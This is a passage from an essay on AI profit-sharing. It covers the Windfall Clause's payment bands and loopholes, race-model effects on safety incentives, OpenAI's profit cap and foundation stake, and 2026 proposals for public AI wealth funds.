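| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these figures only as an illustration. If world output is roughly $120 trillion a year, about its present level, a company that earns $2 trillion would owe:

- nothing on the first $120 billion
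- 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, or $10.8 billion
- 20% of the remaining $800 billion, or $160 billion.

The total is $170.8 billion, or about 8.5% of the company's profit. Divided equally, it would give everyone on Earth about $20 a year.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their report, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything, and they found no company in history that had reached the 20% band. OpenAI, which reportedly takes in about $10 billion a quarter, would owe nothing even if all its revenue were profit.

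The bands apply to each company separately, so the total owed depends on how many companies share the market. Four companies that each earn $1 trillion would owe about $35 billion in total, while a single company that earns $4 trillion would owe $571 billion, about 16 times as much. The Clause raises the most money when one company dominates, which is also when it would be hardest to collect. Companies that signed together could keep the total from depending on how profits are divided among them by basing the rate on their combined profits.

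### How sharing weakens the motive to race

In the 2013 race model, enmity between developers falls if they promise that the winner will spend some of its profits on things the losers also value. They then have less reason to cut safety in order to win.

Bova and colleagues calculate when companies would choose to sign. Suppose five companies compete for a prize, the winner keeps all of it, *µ* is 1, and the companies will learn one another's capabilities once the race begins. Each has one chance in five of winning, and the winner has on average one chance in six of avoiding disaster, so each company has one chance in thirty of winning without a disaster. If all five promised to give away everything they won, none would have a reason to cut safety, and in the model no disaster would occur. A company would gain from even this extreme promise if it valued the good causes more than a thirtieth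 as highly as its own profits.

A leader may also want to sign after it knows it is ahead, contrary to what Bostrom expected. Suppose a close rival forces the leader to accept a 50% risk of disaster, and the leader values good causes half as highly as its own profits. If the leader promises to give away two thirds of the prize, the rival has less reason to overtake it, and the leader can take full precautions. It keeps a third of the prize and values the donation as much as another third, which is better than a 50% chance of the whole prize. This depends on the leader recognising the danger, because a company that believes its AI is already safe would expect sharing to leave it worse off.

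The effect also disappears if companies don't care about the causes at all. The winner's prize is then smaller, but a loser still gets nothing it wants, and companies in the model behave as before. If companies are entirely selfish, paying rivals would ease the race more than paying the poor, so the best arrangement for safety may not be the best one for equality.

The rates in the illustration are also far too low to slow a race much. In a race between five companies that do not know anyone's capability, with *e* and *µ* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 80%. If the winner gives away 8.5% of its profits to causes all five value as highly as their own profits, the risk falls only to about 78%. Even a company that earned 10% of world output would give away 18%, which would bring the risk down to about 76%.

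### Getting out of the promise

A promise changes rivals' behaviour only if they expect the winner to keep it, and a company that owes $171 billion a year has good reason to look for a way out. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several:

- A company could move its profits to a subsidiary or parent that has not signed. The contract can prevent this by covering the whole corporate group and adding up its profits.
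- It could pay the money to shareholders first. US law generally allows dividends only from what remains after a company has accounted for its debts, which would include a payment due under the Clause.
- It could keep its profits low by spending more than it needs to. Basing payments on stock market value would make this harder, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.
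- It could sell its technology to a company that has not signed. The sale price would count as profit, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect a sale to raise at least as much for good causes as keeping the technology would.

The answer about sales is incomplete, because a company could sell early. If it sells an unfinished system for $1 trillion, before anyone knows whether the system will succeed, the company owes less than $9 billion. The buyer might later earn $2 trillion a year and owe nothing. According to *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, a court would not order a company to break its contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith.

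The same analysis argues that breaking the promise may cost less than keeping it. English courts base damages on the other side's losses and ignore any they consider too speculative. A judge might not believe that a company is about to earn more than 1% of world output until it happens. The company could then refuse to pay and let the dispute go to court, where at worst it would probably have to pay what it owed plus legal fees.

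The student recommends letting a panel of experts, chosen in advance, calculate the damages. The student also recommends promising shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. Neither solution is fully reliable. For example, a developer would probably insist on having some experts on the panel who doubt that AI will progress quickly.

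A company this rich might also be able to corrupt or intimidate the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the organisations that will distribute the money an ownership stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. These measures might help, but they would do little if the company had stopped obeying judges.

### Investors and the rising cost of signing

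Investors may prefer companies that have not promised to share their profits, which would put those that have at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that signatories could sell new shares with first claim on their profits. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only when every competitor has joined. No company would then be at a disadvantage for signing early, but a single refusal could stop the plan. Such a contract should carry less antitrust risk than a joint slowdown, because it would not restrict what the companies sell.

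Existing shareholders might also sue, since directors must act in the company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts applying the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, to judge the promise by its expected cost when the company made it. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in 2010 dollars, and would owe $488 billion a year if it did. Weighting the payments by that probability and discounting them by 10% a year gives a cost of about $650 million today. That is only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015, and the company might recover some of it through goodwill and easier recruitment.

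The expected cost rises quickly as a windfall becomes more likely. If the same company had a 5% chance of a windfall, with the profits starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $85 billion, which directors would find much harder to justify. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and described the project as time-sensitive. OpenAI and Anthropic may have more freedom than ordinary companies because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh a public mission against profit.

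No frontier developer is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. That includes OpenAI, which helped pay for the 2020 report.

### Who would distribute the money

O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes the money to be effective, accountable, legitimate to the public and acceptable to the companies. These aims can conflict. Equal cash payments would be simple and hard to abuse, but the charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar. Somebody would have to choose the programmes, and a board that spent $171 billion a year would be very powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest electing some of its members, giving international organisations a say, or letting ordinary people challenge its decisions in court.

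Governments could tax the profits instead. They have more legitimacy than a private board and more power to collect money, but they spend most of their revenue on their own citizens. Companies can sign a contract to send money anywhere, without waiting for Congress. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the Clause.

Under the Clause, a company would share money but not control. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that any shares a company paid out would carry no votes, unlike countries' stakes in some of the proposed joint projects. A company could give away hundreds of billions of dollars and still decide alone how to use the most powerful AI in the world.

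### OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

OpenAI came closest to adopting something like the Clause. From 2019 it limited its first investors to 100 times what they had put in, with any further profit going to its nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. In the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and appoints its board, while Microsoft holds 27%, according to Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*

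Whether the public gained from this change depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps would have let investors receive $1 trillion in total:

| Total returns to OpenAI's owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | $0 | $208 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

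The foundation's stake is better for the public than the cap if OpenAI is merely a very successful company. But the cap would have been much better if one developer captured a large part of the world's wealth, which is the extreme case Bostrom and O'Keefe had in mind. The foundation also has rights to further shares, which could make up some of the difference in that case.

The foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The public has received very little so far. The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. This comparison is a little harsh, since the restructuring took place only in October and the foundation cannot easily sell shares in an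 unlisted company. At the time of the restructuring, OpenAI also announced that the foundation would spend $25 billion, initially on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

The foundation's stake in OpenAI probably does little to reduce the pressure on developers to race. Rivals have no claim on the foundation's money. Its wealth depends on OpenAI doing well, so the foundation's directors have a charitable reason, as well as a commercial one, to want OpenAI to win.

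### Proposals for public funds

In 2026 American politicians began to discuss giving the public a direct stake in AI companies. OpenAI called for a "public wealth fund" in April, according to 鲍's *美国版“AI全民红利”？*. In early June President Trump said he was interested in the government owning shares in leading AI companies and was open to passing the gains on to the public. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law that would make the top companies give 50% of their stock to a public fund. By July OpenAI had offered the government 5% of its shares, according to УНН's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

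These proposals differ greatly in size. Sanders's fund would hold about $7 trillion, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a critical essay by Cameron (2026). That is around $20,000 for each American. If the foundation's 26% stake was worth $140 billion at the end of 2025, a 5% stake was worth about $27 billion, or $80 for each American. The larger transfer had 69% support in a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Republicans in Congress are sceptical of Sanders's bill, and neither fund appears to exist yet.

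Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it creates must benefit humanity. *Democratising AI* (2023) also points out that generative AI draws its value from data that people have produced over centuries. This is an argument for paying people in every country, but Sanders's fund would pay only Americans. A South Korean official's proposal for a "citizen dividend" from AI profits is also limited to one country. The proposed Intelsat for AGI would go further by setting aside some shares for countries that had invested nothing.

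Public ownership could also make governments less willing to restrain AI companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want a fund partly as insurance against regulation. A government that owns half of every frontier developer loses money when it delays a model. David Sacks objects that government ownership would bring the state and the AI companies closer together, which he fears could lead to mass surveillance. Hadshar and Davidson have a similar worry about a single project with close ties to the government. Non-voting shares held by an independent fund would reduce this danger, but the government would still have a financial interest in the companies.

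The public would also have an interest in high prices. If it had owned half of the two companies that pooled their profits and raised their price to $30, it would have received an extra $350 million a month as an owner, while customers would have paid $800 million more.
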